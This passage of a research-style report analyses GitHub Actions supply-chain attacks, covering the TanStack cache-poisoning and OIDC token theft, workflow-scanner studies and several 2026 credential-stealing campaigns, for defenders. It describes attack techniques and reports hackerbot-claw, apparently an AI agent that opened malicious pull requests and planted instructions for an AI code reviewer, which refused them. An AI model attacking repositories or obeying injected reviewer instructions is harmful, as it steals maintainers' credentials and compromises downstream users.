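| 11:31 | The attacker makes the pull request identical to the main branch, closes it and deletes the branch | GitHub's records |
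| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, and a release run starts | GitHub's records; investigators infer that it restored the poisoned files |
| 19:16 | Another merge starts a second release run | GitHub's records |
| 19:20:39 | The first malicious versions reach npm | npm's records |
| 19:26:14 | A second malicious version of each package reaches npm | npm's records |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the malware | Public issue on GitHub |
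| 21:30 | TanStack identifies the cache as the route and empties all its caches | TanStack's account |

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in just under six minutes. By then the pull request had been closed for almost eight hours and showed no changed files. The maintainer who merged the fix at 19:15 had no reason to suspect the pull request.

#### Taking the release job's identity

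TanStack used trusted publishing, so it had no npm password for the attacker to steal. It had configured npm to accept releases from one workflow in its repository, and that workflow had permission to request OIDC tokens. The malicious files in the restored cache ran while the release job built and tested the project. They found the runner application's process, read its memory and extracted an OIDC token, then used the token to upload packages to npm directly.

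The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the project's tests and GitHub skipped the step, marking both runs as failed. The malware could still publish to npm because the trust rule named the workflow, not a particular step. TanStack acknowledges that any code in a workflow set up this way can obtain a publishing token, with no review of each release. Nx had added such a review after its own attack.

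TanStack gives two conflicting accounts of how the malware got the token. In its timeline, the malware requested a new one using the workflow's permission, but in its analysis of the cause, the malware copied one from memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026) gives the second account. Code that has taken over the job could use either method, so the remedy is the same.

SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* instead claims that the attacker published the packages with a stolen GitHub login token, which appeared half an hour later in a commit message on the attacker's fork. This explanation is less convincing because the malicious packages carried provenance signed with the release workflow's identity. The commit message also threatened to wipe the owner's computer if anyone revoked the token, which fits a token from an infected developer's machine at least as well as one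 from a runner.

#### What remains an inference

Nobody has published a record that directly connects the pull request to the poisoned cache entry. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that GitHub's audit log has no documented event for saving a cache entry, and that GitHub's list of cache entries doesn't identify the run or user that created each entry.

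When TanStack published its postmortem, it still had to confirm from the logs that the size-measuring job had used the caching step. SafeDep supplies much of the missing evidence by reproducing the setup action as it was before the attack, with the caching step and the matching key. The timing also fits, because the cache entry appeared 18 minutes after the malicious push and two minutes before the attacker cleaned up. TanStack also says the script was written to plant files under that key. Together, this evidence makes a strong circumstantial case that the job used the caching step.

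SafeDep's description of the preparations is less convincing. SafeDep counts at least eight pushes in two attempts and says that each triggered the vulnerable workflow. But three of those pushes came before 01:00, almost ten hours before the pull request was opened, and a `pull_request_target` workflow cannot start without a pull request. Those three pushes could not have poisoned the cache unless the attacker had opened another pull request that nobody has reported.

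#### Cleaning up

Anyone who installed an affected version ran the malware, which looked for cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and private keys. If the victim maintained other npm packages, the malware tried to publish infected versions of those too. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was hit the same day.

npm doesn't let a project unpublish a package that others depend on, so TanStack marked the malicious versions as deprecated and waited for npm's staff to remove them, which it says added hours of exposure. SafeDep reports that TanStack fixed the workflows by changing the trigger to `pull_request`, then changing the cache key so that no job would restore an old entry, and the next morning turning off caching in the shared setup action.

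GitHub's June restriction on the default branch's cache closed the route used at TanStack, but workflows that start on a push or a schedule can still write to that cache. A scheduled test with no secrets could therefore poison a release if it installed a compromised library, a danger Khan pointed out in 2024. GitHub announced the change for its online service and the version that stores customers' data in a chosen region, but did not mention GitHub Enterprise Server.

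### Valid provenance for malicious packages

Missing provenance gave away the malicious Nx packages. TanStack's malicious packages had provenance, and it was valid.

A build job creates a provenance record by presenting its OIDC token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Someone who steals only an npm password and publishes from their own computer can't get this record for the project's workflow. Users can detect such a theft by checking for the record, but npm doesn't require the check, and nothing had stopped users from installing the unsigned Nx packages.

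At TanStack, the attacker's code was already inside the release job. The records correctly showed that the project's own workflow had published the packages from its main branch on a GitHub-hosted runner, but they could not show that the job had unpacked malicious files from a cache. Checking that the packages came from the expected repository and workflow would not have caught the attack, because both were correct.

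Khan had demonstrated this in May 2024, days after GitHub announced a public test of signed build records. Khan wrote a small program to print "Hello, World!", then used a poisoned cache to make the finished program print something else. The altered program still had a valid signed record linking it to the harmless source code. A user would have had to take the program apart to find the change.

After the TanStack attack, several reports said the malicious packages met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a set of standards for secure software builds. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standards, replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to stop a build from poisoning another build's cache or accessing the service's signing keys.

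SLSA argues that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the attack. This is true almost by definition, since Level 3 forbids the cache poisoning that the attack relied on, but it doesn't explain how a user could tell whether a service follows that rule. In 2024, Khan thought that a release build using GitHub's cache could not qualify for Level 3. According to SLSA, projects on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by running the build in a shared workflow that they do not write themselves, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

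The one warning sign outside the signed records was that both release runs had failed, yet new packages had appeared. SLSA notes that standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether the run succeeded, and suggests that an alert for packages published by failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. Such an alert would have worked here only because the malware broke TanStack's tests. TanStack considers this luck, since an attacker who left the tests working could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

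## How common vulnerable workflows are

The intrusions at Nx, Trivy and TanStack each began with an unsafe workflow. Researchers have estimated how common such workflows are using static analysis, in which a program checks workflow files for signs of weakness without running them. Their figures range from well under 1% of workflows to nearly all of them, mostly because the studies count different things. Some count any departure from GitHub's security advice, while others count only flaws that could let an outsider take over a job that holds credentials.

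### A survey from 2021

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties that any CI/CD service should have. Only authorised people should be able to add or change workflows (admittance control) and choose the events that start them (execution control). A project should know what code its workflows run, and that code should not change unexpectedly (code control). A secret should reach only the steps that the workflow explicitly gives it to (access to secrets). GitHub guaranteed none of these properties. Of the five services compared, only GitLab fully kept secrets from steps that had not been given them.

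They then examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 public repositories. They found the repositories by searching an archive of GitHub events up to July 2021 for activity by GitHub's automated account. This method missed projects whose workflows only ran tests and never changed anything on GitHub, so the sample probably overrepresents workflows that need write access.

"Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows" found that 99.8% of workflows had more access than they should, because only about 900 workflow files contained a `permissions` setting and GitHub then gave jobs a writable token by default. Many of the other workflows were less exposed than this suggests, since a pull request from a fork gets a read-only token regardless of the file's settings. The figure is also out of date for newer projects, whose tokens are read-only by default.

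Koishybayev and colleagues also found that 23.7% of workflows started on a pull request and used code from the repository. They point out that an attacker could run arbitrary code in these workflows, but this is how projects ordinarily test outsiders' changes, usually in a job with no secrets.

The results on third-party actions are less outdated. Of about 600,000 references to such actions, only 1% used a commit hash. Nearly all the rest used a tag or branch name, which exposed them to the kind of attack that hit `tj-actions/changed-files` four years later. About 18% of repositories used a version of an action that lacked a security fix, but only 582 (0.3%) used one that lacked a fix the researchers rated as high severity.

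More recently, Kubo, Kanei and colleagues studied 338,812 public repositories and surveyed over 100 developers. They too found that few projects followed GitHub's security advice.

### How ARGUS follows untrusted text

A simple scanner can find expression injection by searching for places where a workflow pastes an outsider's text directly into a shell command, but it will miss cases where the text passes through other steps first. *Argus* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, also called ARGUS, that uses taint analysis to find these cases too. The program marks every value an outsider controls as tainted, along with any value that a later step derives from it. It raises an alert if a tainted value reaches a place where it could run as a command.

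One flaw it found was in Dynamo, an open-source project with 1,300 stars on GitHub. The workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue, and the issue's text took this route:

1. The workflow stored the text in an environment variable.
2. A step passed the variable to a third-party action, which replaced double quotation marks with hyphens.
3. The action returned the altered text as an output.
4. A later step pasted that output into a shell command.

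Removing the quotation marks stopped an outsider from ending the quoted string early. But the shell also runs commands inside double quotes if they are wrapped in `$(...)` or backticks, so an outsider could still have stolen the job's token.

To follow the text through step 2, ARGUS analyses each action in advance and records which inputs can reach an output or a command. It then goes through the steps of a workflow's jobs in the order the jobs run. At each step that calls an action, it uses the record for that action to carry the taint forward. This lets it find a flaw that is not apparent from either the workflow or the action alone.

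Muralee and colleagues found 80 actions that contain the whole flaw themselves. One put the title of a new issue into a command, which endangered all 64 workflows that used the action, including one at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Another was `tj-actions/branch-names`, from the same organisation as `tj-actions/changed-files`.

### What the 0.16% counts

In late 2022, the ARGUS team collected 2,778,483 workflows from about a million public repositories. ARGUS raised alerts on 27,465 of them, about 1%, and sorted the alerts by severity. The team then manually checked all the high-severity alerts and a random sample of the rest.

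| Severity | What the flaw allows | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | An outsider can start a job that has secrets or a writable token, without approval | 3,643 | 3,643 | 3,322 |
| Medium | The same, but a maintainer must first accept a commit containing the hostile text | 7,443 | 1,000 | 985 |
| Low | An outsider can run commands in a job with a read-only token and no secrets | 16,379 | 1,000 | 991 |

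The paper counts 4,307 workflows as critical, or 0.16% of the total, by adding the confirmed high- and medium-severity cases. This underestimates the two groups, because nobody checked the other 6,443 medium alerts. If those were correct as often as the sampled ones, the count would be about 10,650, or 0.38%. But "critical" is a strong word for the medium cases, which require a maintainer to overlook hostile text in a commit message or an author's email address. The confirmed high-severity cases alone make up 0.12% of the total.

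Some of the high-severity cases depend on an undocumented GitHub behaviour that the team discovered. Anyone could open a pull request between two existing branches of a project, without write access to either, and the resulting run received the project's secrets. The outsider controlled only the pull request's title and description, which is enough for expression injection. Excluding the cases that depend on this behaviour reduces the number of high-severity alerts from 3,643 to 3,244.

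#### How accurate ARGUS is

Of the 5,643 alerts the team checked, 94% were correct. Some false alarms came from workflows that only tested whether a comment contained a certain phrase, so the outsider's text never reached the shell.

It is harder to tell how many flaws ARGUS missed. The team examined 100 random workflows that it had passed as safe and found no flaws. This is weak evidence because flaws are rare. Even if ARGUS had missed as many as it found, only about one in 100 of the workflows it passed would have been flawed, and there would have been more than a one-in-three chance that a sample of 100 contained none. ARGUS also could not analyse actions packaged as Docker containers, which were about 30% of the actions in the study. And it searched for injected text, not for pwn requests in which a workflow runs a fork's files, so the 0.16% figure does not include workflows with the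 kind of flaw that exposed Trivy.

ARGUS found many more flaws than earlier tools. Of the 4,307 critical cases, a query written by GitHub's security team found 1,527 and GHAST, the scanner built by Benedetti and colleagues, found 744, so ARGUS found about three times as many as the query and six times as many as GHAST. The paper claims a factor of more than seven, which seems to come from comparing total alerts, including unchecked ones. ARGUS also missed no flaws in this comparison, but only because the list of real flaws was drawn from its own alerts. The other tools would not have added much to that list, since GitHub's query raised no alerts that ARGUS had not, and the 362 that only GHAST raised were all false.

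#### Telling the maintainers

GitHub Security Lab advised the team to report the flaws through GitHub's private reporting feature. Few projects had turned it on, so the researchers opened public issues in 1,730 repositories with vulnerable workflows, asking the maintainers to enable it. By the time they wrote the paper, they had sent only 185 reports about workflows, of which maintainers had confirmed 95 and fixed 93. Most affected projects had not yet received details, so the small number of fixes doesn't mean maintainers disagreed with the findings.

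### Why scanners disagree

Current scanners give very different counts even for the same files. Fares and colleagues ran nine open-source scanners on 2,722 workflows they collected in February 2026 from popular repositories of nine large technology companies. Five of the scanners look for injection, and four of those also look for risky triggers such as `pull_request_target`.

| Scanner | Injection findings | Workflows with one | Risky-trigger findings | Workflows with one |
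|---|---|---|---|---|
| scorecard | 5 | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| actionlint | 31 | 21 | Not checked | Not checked |
| poutine | 107 | 61 | 201 | 112 |
| semgrep | 255 | 128 | 15 | 10 |
| zizmor | 1,778 | 432 | 196 | 184 |

The scanner with the most injection findings reported more than 350 times as many as the scanner with the fewest. zizmor reports any expression that a workflow inserts into a command or script, while scorecard reported only a narrow pattern involving commit messages.

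The trigger counts also differ because the tools check for different things. zizmor reports any workflow with a privileged trigger and found 184 (7%), many of which may only label pull requests. scorecard and semgrep report a workflow only if it also has a step that fetches the outsider's code, and they found 11 and 10, or about 0.4%. That lower figure is probably more useful for estimating possible pwn requests, but it comes from companies that can afford security staff and predates the June 2026 restriction on `actions/checkout`.

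To check the findings, the researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand. They confirmed 448 weaknesses, with at least one in 50 of the 54 workflows. Calling 93% of workflows vulnerable would be misleading, because 330 of the weaknesses were unpinned actions or other dependencies, and another 29 were workflows that ran no security checks. An attacker can't exploit a missing check on its own. The researchers confirmed injection in five workflows and a risky trigger in three.

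The study then compared poutine and zizmor on the seven kinds of weakness that both look for, which do not include unpinned actions. poutine found only 11% of the weaknesses, and 57% of its findings were correct. zizmor found 59%, but only 23% of its findings were correct. With so few confirmed cases, these percentages could easily change in a larger sample. They still suggest that maintainers shouldn't be too reassured by a clean result from poutine, and that they will have to sort through any long list from zizmor.

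### Fixes that don't reach older branches

Many projects keep a branch for each released version so users can get fixes without moving to the newest code. Each branch has its own copy of the workflow files, so a maintainer who fixes one copy has to apply the fix to the others, which is called backporting.

Ma and colleagues ran zizmor on workflow files before and after each of 1.9 million changes, and found 69,865 changes that removed a weakness without adding another. In June 2026, they looked for the same weaknesses on 474,490 release branches of the same projects. The weakness was still there on 47.3% of the branches and gone on 16.6%. The rest did not have the workflow. Among branches that had the workflow, 74% still had the weakness.

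Projects with many branches count heavily in these percentages. One project had 2,971 branches that lacked a fix. The share of projects with at least one such branch was 29.6%.

When maintainers later carried a fix over to another branch, they took a median of 243 days. This figure covers only 19,476 branches, more than a quarter of them from a single project. It leaves out the 224,392 branches that still had the weakness, so the weakness typically lasts longer than 243 days.

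Branches stay unfixed partly because the work is tedious. On 60.5% of the unfixed branches, the lines the maintainer had changed were no longer in the same place, because someone had renamed a job or reordered the steps. Ma and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to help adapt the fix to each branch. It produced a patch that passed their automated checks for 68% of 12,000 files, compared with 18% for copying the change across.

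#### Is zizmor right 23% or 97% of the time?

The backporting study relies on zizmor and reports that 96.8% of the scanner's findings were correct in a sample of 200 files. Fares and colleagues found only 23% correct, probably mainly because their figure excludes unpinned actions, which are common and easy to recognise. When they tested zizmor separately on unpinned dependencies, all its findings were correct. The two teams also used different versions of zizmor and may have defined a correct finding differently, since a workflow can break one of zizmor's rules without necessarily having a weakness.

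#### Can an attacker still use the old copies?

Whether an old copy is dangerous depends on how the workflow starts. Since GitHub changed its rules in December 2025, outsiders can no longer start old copies of `pull_request_target` workflows. The study's audit took place six months later, so outsiders could already no longer exploit some of the weaknesses it counted.

Unpinned actions are still a danger on old branches. An attacker who takes over an action can wait for a maintainer to push a fix to the branch or publish a release from it, either of which may start the workflow with credentials. Unpinned actions were also among the weaknesses that maintainers most often left in place. They remained on 92% of the relevant branches that still had the workflow, compared with 33% for dangerous triggers.

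Many of the old branches are still in use, so their workflows could still run and leak credentials. In a random sample, 54% of the vulnerable branches had received a commit in the previous two years.

Maintainers' replies also suggest how much the leftover flaws matter. Ma and colleagues sent patches to projects whose vulnerable branches had been updated most recently. Of 176 reports, maintainers confirmed 44, declined 62 and did not answer 70. Among those who declined, 34 had no plans to maintain the branch and 22 thought the weakness did not apply to them. Maintainers completed 16 fixes, 14 of them by deleting the branch rather than backporting the patch.

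### Trying the attacks

Attacking a suspicious workflow is the surest way to find out whether it is exploitable. *Dangerous by default* (Chierici, 2025) describes how researchers at Sysdig, which sells security software, searched GitHub for `pull_request_target` workflows that fetched and ran outsiders' code. They say they got into dozens of projects, and give details of three.

Commands placed in the installation script of Spotipy, a Python library for using Spotify's music service, ran in a CI job and exposed a token with write access to the repository. Almost the same method worked on a repository of attack-detection rules run by MITRE, a US research organisation.

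The third project belonged to Splunk, which makes software for analysing security data. Its maintainers had limited the token to reading the repository's content, so the researchers could not use it to change code. But the job also held a username and password for another service, which the researchers took. A scanner could have flagged all three workflows for the same reason, although an attacker could gain quite different things from them.

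MITRE fixed its workflow within a day. Splunk fixed its own within a week but never replied, so Sysdig could not say how sensitive the password was.

Sysdig has a commercial reason to make the problem look serious, and it uses the article to recommend its own open-source monitoring tool. The exploits are credible, because Spotipy published a security advisory and MITRE acknowledged the report. But Sysdig does not say how many workflows it tried without success, so its "dozens" can't be turned into a rate.

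The same pattern still appeared in well-known projects the next year. JFrog, another security vendor, found it in the official package repository of Typst, a typesetting system. *pull_request_target Exploitation* (Haryati, 2026) reports that JFrog's researchers demonstrated that they could steal tokens and write to the repository. The job also held a key that could create new tokens for other repositories in the organisation.

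### Why a fraction of a percent is enough

The 0.12% rate in the ARGUS study amounted to 3,322 workflows that a stranger could have attacked without anyone's approval. Attackers don't have to pick workflows at random, because the files are public and they can search them with the same tools as researchers. In 2026, one attacker opened over 500 malicious pull requests and compromised at least two npm packages, according to Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor*.

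About three-quarters of the flaws that Muralee and colleagues confirmed, including the low-severity ones, were in repositories with no GitHub stars, and only 203 were in repositories with more than 500. Most of the vulnerable projects would therefore have been poor targets, but a workflow's value to an attacker also depends on what its credentials give access to. The theft of one token from SpotBugs eventually exposed users of `tj-actions/changed-files`, which no scan of the SpotBugs workflow file could have predicted.

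### What workflow files leave out

A scanner that reads only workflow files can find a secret's name, but it can't determine what the secret gives access to, what the project's default token permissions are, or whether maintainers must approve an outsider's run. It may therefore flag a workflow that a setting stored elsewhere makes harmless, or miss one that such a setting makes dangerous.

Self-hosted runners are particularly hard to count. Koishybayev and colleagues found 565 public repositories that used them, including 292 where a pull request could start a job on one. These are minimum figures, because owners can give their runners any label and a scanner may not recognise it. The workflow file also doesn't show whether the machine keeps its state between jobs or what else is on its network. A scan of the workflow that Khan used against GitHub would not have found a self-hosted runner,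 because Khan's own pull request added the self-hosted machines.

All of these studies used public repositories. Pwn requests are less of a danger in private ones because strangers ordinarily can't open pull requests there, but a compromised action or a stolen employee token works just as well. At Intel, the repository that led Khan to an administrator's token for the whole company was private, so none of these scans would have counted it.

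## Large attack campaigns and how often they succeeded

Surveys of workflow files estimate how many projects an outsider could attack. In 2026, several attackers targeted many projects at once, and the results give some idea of how often such attacks work. Three counts matter for each campaign, though published reports often mix them: how many repositories the attacker tried, how many ran the attacker's code, and how many lost a useful credential. A working cloud key is useful because it can open other systems, but a read-only `GITHUB_TOKEN` that expires with its job is worth little to a thief.

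### hackerbot-claw's seven targets

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw, whose targets included Trivy, appeared on February 20, 2026. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. According to Sharma, the account opened at least 12 pull requests against seven known repositories between February 21 and March 2.

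It used a pwn request or expression injection against six of them to try to make the runner download and execute a script. It put commands in branch names and, at the monitoring software company Datadog, in file names. Anyone could start several of the workflows by posting a certain comment, because the workflows didn't check who had written it.

| Target | What the attacker supplied | Did the code run? | Credential known to be stolen |
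|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | A program that checks contributions | Yes | `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access |
| Akri, a Kubernetes project | A script that updates version numbers | Yes | None |
| Trivy | An action that installs Go | Yes | Personal access token |
| Microsoft's `ai-discovery-agent` | A branch name | Probably: a step that should take milliseconds took over two minutes | None |
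| Datadog's `datadog-iac-scanner` | File names | Probably: the log has a similar gap, and Datadog made emergency fixes within nine hours | None |
| RustPython, a version of Python | A branch name | Partly: the shell started the attacker's command, which failed before downloading the script | None |
| `ambient-code/platform` | Instructions for an AI reviewer | No: the reviewer refused them | None |

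Sharma's article gives the number of successful attacks as "at least 4", 5 and "at least 6" in different places. These are probably counts from different dates, because Sharma published the article on March 1 and added to it as more became known. Awesome-go, Akri, Microsoft and Datadog make four. Trivy was probably added later as the fifth, because its repository had disappeared when Sharma first wrote and the theft of its token became public only afterward. RustPython, which the account attacked on March 2, is the sixth if a command that failed halfway counts as a success.

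Genkin's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* (2026) also counted at least six repositories on March 2. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) gives the figure as "more than half", which fits any of these numbers. Wiz counts seven successful attacks by the account, which is too many because the AI reviewer at `ambient-code/platform` refused the account's instructions. Three attacks succeeded under the strictest definition, which requires direct evidence that the attacker's code ran.

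Only two targets, awesome-go and Trivy, are known to have lost a credential. At awesome-go, the attacker needed six pull requests over 18 hours, and the first four failed because of errors fetching the code. The stolen token could change the project's files and merge pull requests, but it expired when the job ended, and Sharma does not describe anyone using it. The token stolen from Trivy remained valid after the job, and whoever held it deleted years of releases.

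The account's success rate of six out of seven is less remarkable because it chose its targets by scanning public repositories for known weaknesses. Nobody has published how many repositories it scanned but did not attack. Failed attempts against obscure projects may also have gone unnoticed.

### prt-scan: hundreds of pull requests, few useful credentials

The prt-scan campaign, named after the branches it created, was much less selective. Wiz traced it to six accounts, the first of which started on March 11, 2026. The attacker searched for repositories that used `pull_request_target` and sent each a pull request titled "ci: update build configuration". In each pull request, the attacker hid malicious code in a file that the project's build or tests were likely to run.

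Wiz counts well over 500 pull requests in total, including more than 475 that the last account opened in 26 hours. SafeDep's *prt-scan* reports 256 from the same account because SafeDep counted on April 3, while the attacker was still opening more. Maintainers had merged none of the 256, but a pwn request can succeed without being merged.

Wiz analysed over 450 of the attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the successes were against small hobby projects and exposed only the job's short-lived GitHub credentials. Well below 10% of attempts therefore gave the attacker a useful credential, though Wiz doesn't give a figure.

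Some victims lost more. Wiz verified thefts of keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the web-hosting companies Cloudflare and Netlify. The attacker also compromised 106 versions of two npm packages that shared a maintainer. In another case, a background program left by the attacker waited for a later test step and captured a real Amazon secret key but not the matching key ID. Amazon requires both, so the attacker couldn't use the secret key alone.

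SafeDep describes one project, a plug-in for the note-taking program Obsidian, as a confirmed compromise. The project's workflow fetched and ran the malicious code in a job that had access to a personal access token. SafeDep confirmed that the code ran, but not that the attacker got the token. The malware was designed to post some of what it stole as comments on the pull request, and SafeDep found no such comments. The attacker may still have copied the token from the job's log.

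The campaign failed so often partly because its author misunderstood GitHub's permissions. The malware tried to create workflows and add approval labels with tokens that usually lacked permission to do either. It also put a Rust build file into a Python project.

Wiz reports that larger projects, including the error-tracking service Sentry and the Linux distribution NixOS, blocked the attack through a combination of required approval for first-time contributors, workflows that only certain people could start, and triggers limited to changes in certain files. GitHub's own approval rule doesn't cover `pull_request_target`, so approval would have protected secrets only in projects that had built their own check into the privileged workflow.

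### Why fork rules do not stop a stolen account

hackerbot-claw and prt-scan needed to find a mistake in a workflow. The attackers in three other campaigns, GhostAction, Gheist and wfx-loot, had stolen developers' GitHub credentials and could write to repositories directly.

GitHub's restrictions on outsiders apply only to changes from forks. GitHub treats a commit from someone with write access as the project's own work, so an intruder who has that access can add a workflow that requests every secret, even if the existing workflows have no vulnerabilities. Blocking `pull_request_target` doesn't prevent this, because the intruder doesn't use it.

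Limiting the `GITHUB_TOKEN` doesn't help either, because the attacker already has a token with more permissions. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reproduces that campaign's workflow, which gave its own token no permissions and still requested all the repository's secrets.

Many of the stolen credentials probably came from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and tokens from a computer. The security company Hudson Rock examined a similar campaign from May 2026, called Megalodon, and matched 331 of 978 affected usernames to infected computers, according to The Hacker News (2026). This is good evidence for about a third of the accounts, though Hudson Rock called it a "definitive conclusion" about the source of the credentials. Email addresses linked some other accounts to infections, but finding an infected computer doesn't prove that a particular token was stolen from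 it.

### GhostAction

According to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), the GhostAction attacker read a repository's workflow files to learn the names of its secrets, then added a workflow, disguised as a security check, that sent those secrets to a server. The campaign had affected 817 repositories and taken 3,325 secrets when it came to light in September 2025.

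GitGuardian later found the workflow in 772 public repositories between August 31 and September 30, 2026, requesting 2,577 secrets. This is the number of secrets targeted, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier total of secrets stolen. Some may never have reached the attacker, because GitHub's hold on suspicious public runs was already in force. Ernicke's *Supply-Chain-Schutz* presents the hold as a response to the growing misuse of hijacked accounts.

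A larger wave began on October 7. By October 9, the security company Socket had found more than 500 accounts that had added the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories, according to The Hacker News. Socket's own article from the same day, *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026), has a far smaller number in its title, perhaps because Socket wrote it before the count grew. The attacker used one developer's account to push the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. These figures count planted workflows, so they don't measure how many ran.

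The October version also searched each repository's files and full edit history for cloud and AI credentials. Developers sometimes commit a password by accident and then delete it, but it remains in the history.

### Gheist

McCarthy and Ramati of Wiz followed Gheist from September 15, 2026. By late October, they had recovered more than 13,500 branches the attacker had created from over 850 stolen accounts. Each branch contained a workflow that printed the repository's secrets to the log in an encoded form that GitHub's redaction missed. The attacker downloaded the log through GitHub, so the secrets never went to an outside server, and deleted the run seconds later.

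GitHub had held every public run the researchers checked, and none of the malicious code in them had executed. But the hold did not apply to private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, where audit logs showed that the attacker's runs had finished. Amazon's logs also recorded workflows on the attacker's branches logging in to cloud accounts. In one case, somebody used an organisation's cloud credentials a few hours later to list the contents of its secret store.

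Gheist's successes were in private repositories, so a researcher who could see only public ones would have concluded that it failed completely. Evidence of the successes has to come from the private repositories' owners.

On October 19, the attacker added a job for self-hosted runners that tried to escape the runner's container and search the host computer for credentials. It tried to start a new Docker container with the host's whole disk attached. The rest of the campaign did not need to break out of the runner. The job contained several bugs, and GitHub also held it in the public repositories that the researchers checked.

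### wfx-loot: from 61,764 probes to 1,835 runs

The largest of these campaigns, which Aikido named wfx-loot in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*, began on November 10, 2026. The attacker first opened a harmless pull request for each repository that a stolen account could reach, to test whether the account could write to it. In some repositories, the attacker then pushed a credential-stealing script of about 1,500 lines, usually inside an existing workflow. The attacker generally reverted the change within minutes and deleted the run and its logs.

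Aikido, a security software company, counted 4,837 stolen accounts and 61,764 repositories that received the test pull request, or about 13 repositories per account. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that 10,431 of these pull requests went to repositories that the account holder did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member. One developer's stolen token could therefore expose the secrets in other people's projects.

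Aikido first found that the script had run in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, published a day later, reports at least 1,835, or 3.0% of the repositories tested.

StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains that the attacker pushed the script to thousands of repositories and that the test pull requests did not contain it. SafeDep's count of 8,093, which The Hacker News also reports, supports the figure of thousands. The title of Aikido's report instead suggests that tens of thousands of repositories received the script, and Zorz repeats this.

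If both companies' counts are about right, the script ran in roughly 23% of the repositories that received it. This is an estimate, because SafeDep searched public repositories' default branches and stopped later than Aikido did. The 3% doesn't measure how well projects resisted the script, since most of the tested repositories never received it.

GitHub's approval hold did not stop the script everywhere. McCarthy and Ramati wrote that "the control worked" against Gheist, but two weeks later wfx-loot ran in at least 1,835 public repositories. One possible reason is that Gheist added a nearly identical new workflow each time, while wfx-loot mostly changed existing ones.

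#### What wfx-loot's victims lost

The number of victims that lost useful credentials is uncertain. TechRadar reports that the attacker took credentials from all 1,835 repositories, while The Hacker News says the attacker has "likely" collected them. Some of those workflows may have had little worth stealing. Because the logs were deleted, a gap in a project's run numbers may be the only sign that the script ran. That gap doesn't show what the script found, so an owner has to assume the script took every secret the workflow could reach.

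Replacing those secrets may not be enough. Zorz reports that the script used stolen cloud credentials to create new long-lived Amazon keys and to change an Amazon role so that any Amazon account could use it. It also configured Microsoft's cloud to accept logins from workflows in the compromised repository. This is the same kind of trust rule projects set up for OIDC, and it keeps working after the owner replaces every stored secret.

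How the attacker got most of the accounts is still unknown. StepSecurity found 173 test pull requests that the attacker had opened with tokens issued to an app from Fly.io, a cloud-hosting company, but it had no evidence that anyone had broken into Fly.io itself. On the morning of November 12, StepSecurity counted more than 63,000 pull requests and found that the attacker was still opening new ones, so Aikido's totals are not final.

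Accounts that GhostAction had hit in October were much more likely to appear in wfx-loot. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the script inside workflow files that GhostAction had left behind. The overlap suggests that many owners had not cleaned up after the first intrusion. Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns. Adding their totals would count some victims twice.

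Attackers kept finding other uses for hijacked accounts. *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions* (McDaniel, November 20, 2026) describes a campaign that used GitHub's runners to attack websites built with Next.js, then published the stolen secrets in public repositories. A count of leaks from build jobs should exclude these secrets because they came from web servers.

### How far the counts can be compared

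| Campaign | Tried | Attacker's code ran | Useful credentials lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | 7 known repositories | 3 confirmed, 2 probable, 1 partial | 2 tokens stolen, 1 of them known to have been used |
| prt-scan | Over 500 pull requests | Fewer than 10% of about 450 attempts succeeded | Some cloud keys and tokens; 2 npm packages compromised |
| GhostAction, September 2026 | 772 public repositories | Unclear | Unclear; 2,577 secrets targeted |
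| Gheist | Over 13,500 branches | No public runs that researchers checked; some private ones | Cloud credentials from at least one organisation |
| wfx-loot | 61,764 repositories tested | At least 1,835 repositories | Unclear |

The percentages are a poor guide to which method was the most dangerous. wfx-loot had the lowest success rate that can be calculated, 3%, but it had far more victims than prt-scan, which had a few dozen.

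Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell protection against these attacks and have a reason to put the largest number in the title. Their evidence is often good, because others can check the commits and pull requests in public repositories, and rival companies sometimes do. The number of repositories targeted is therefore usually the most reliable figure. Stolen credentials are much harder to count, because the proof is often in deleted logs or a cloud provider's records.

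Private repositories are a larger gap in these counts. In 2025, GitGuardian found that one account hijacked by GhostAction had pushed malicious commits to at least five other public repositories and an estimated ten private ones. If other accounts were similar, public counts miss most of the repositories reached through stolen credentials. Zorz reported that the wfx-loot script also had settings for private repositories, but Aikido could not see whether it ran in any.

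Claims about AI's role in these attacks are even harder to check. On March 1, OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, circulated an advisory that called hackerbot-claw an autonomous campaign, but an account's profile can say "autonomous" without it being true. The account's varied techniques and repeated corrections are consistent with either an AI agent or a person using a model to write code, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which it was.

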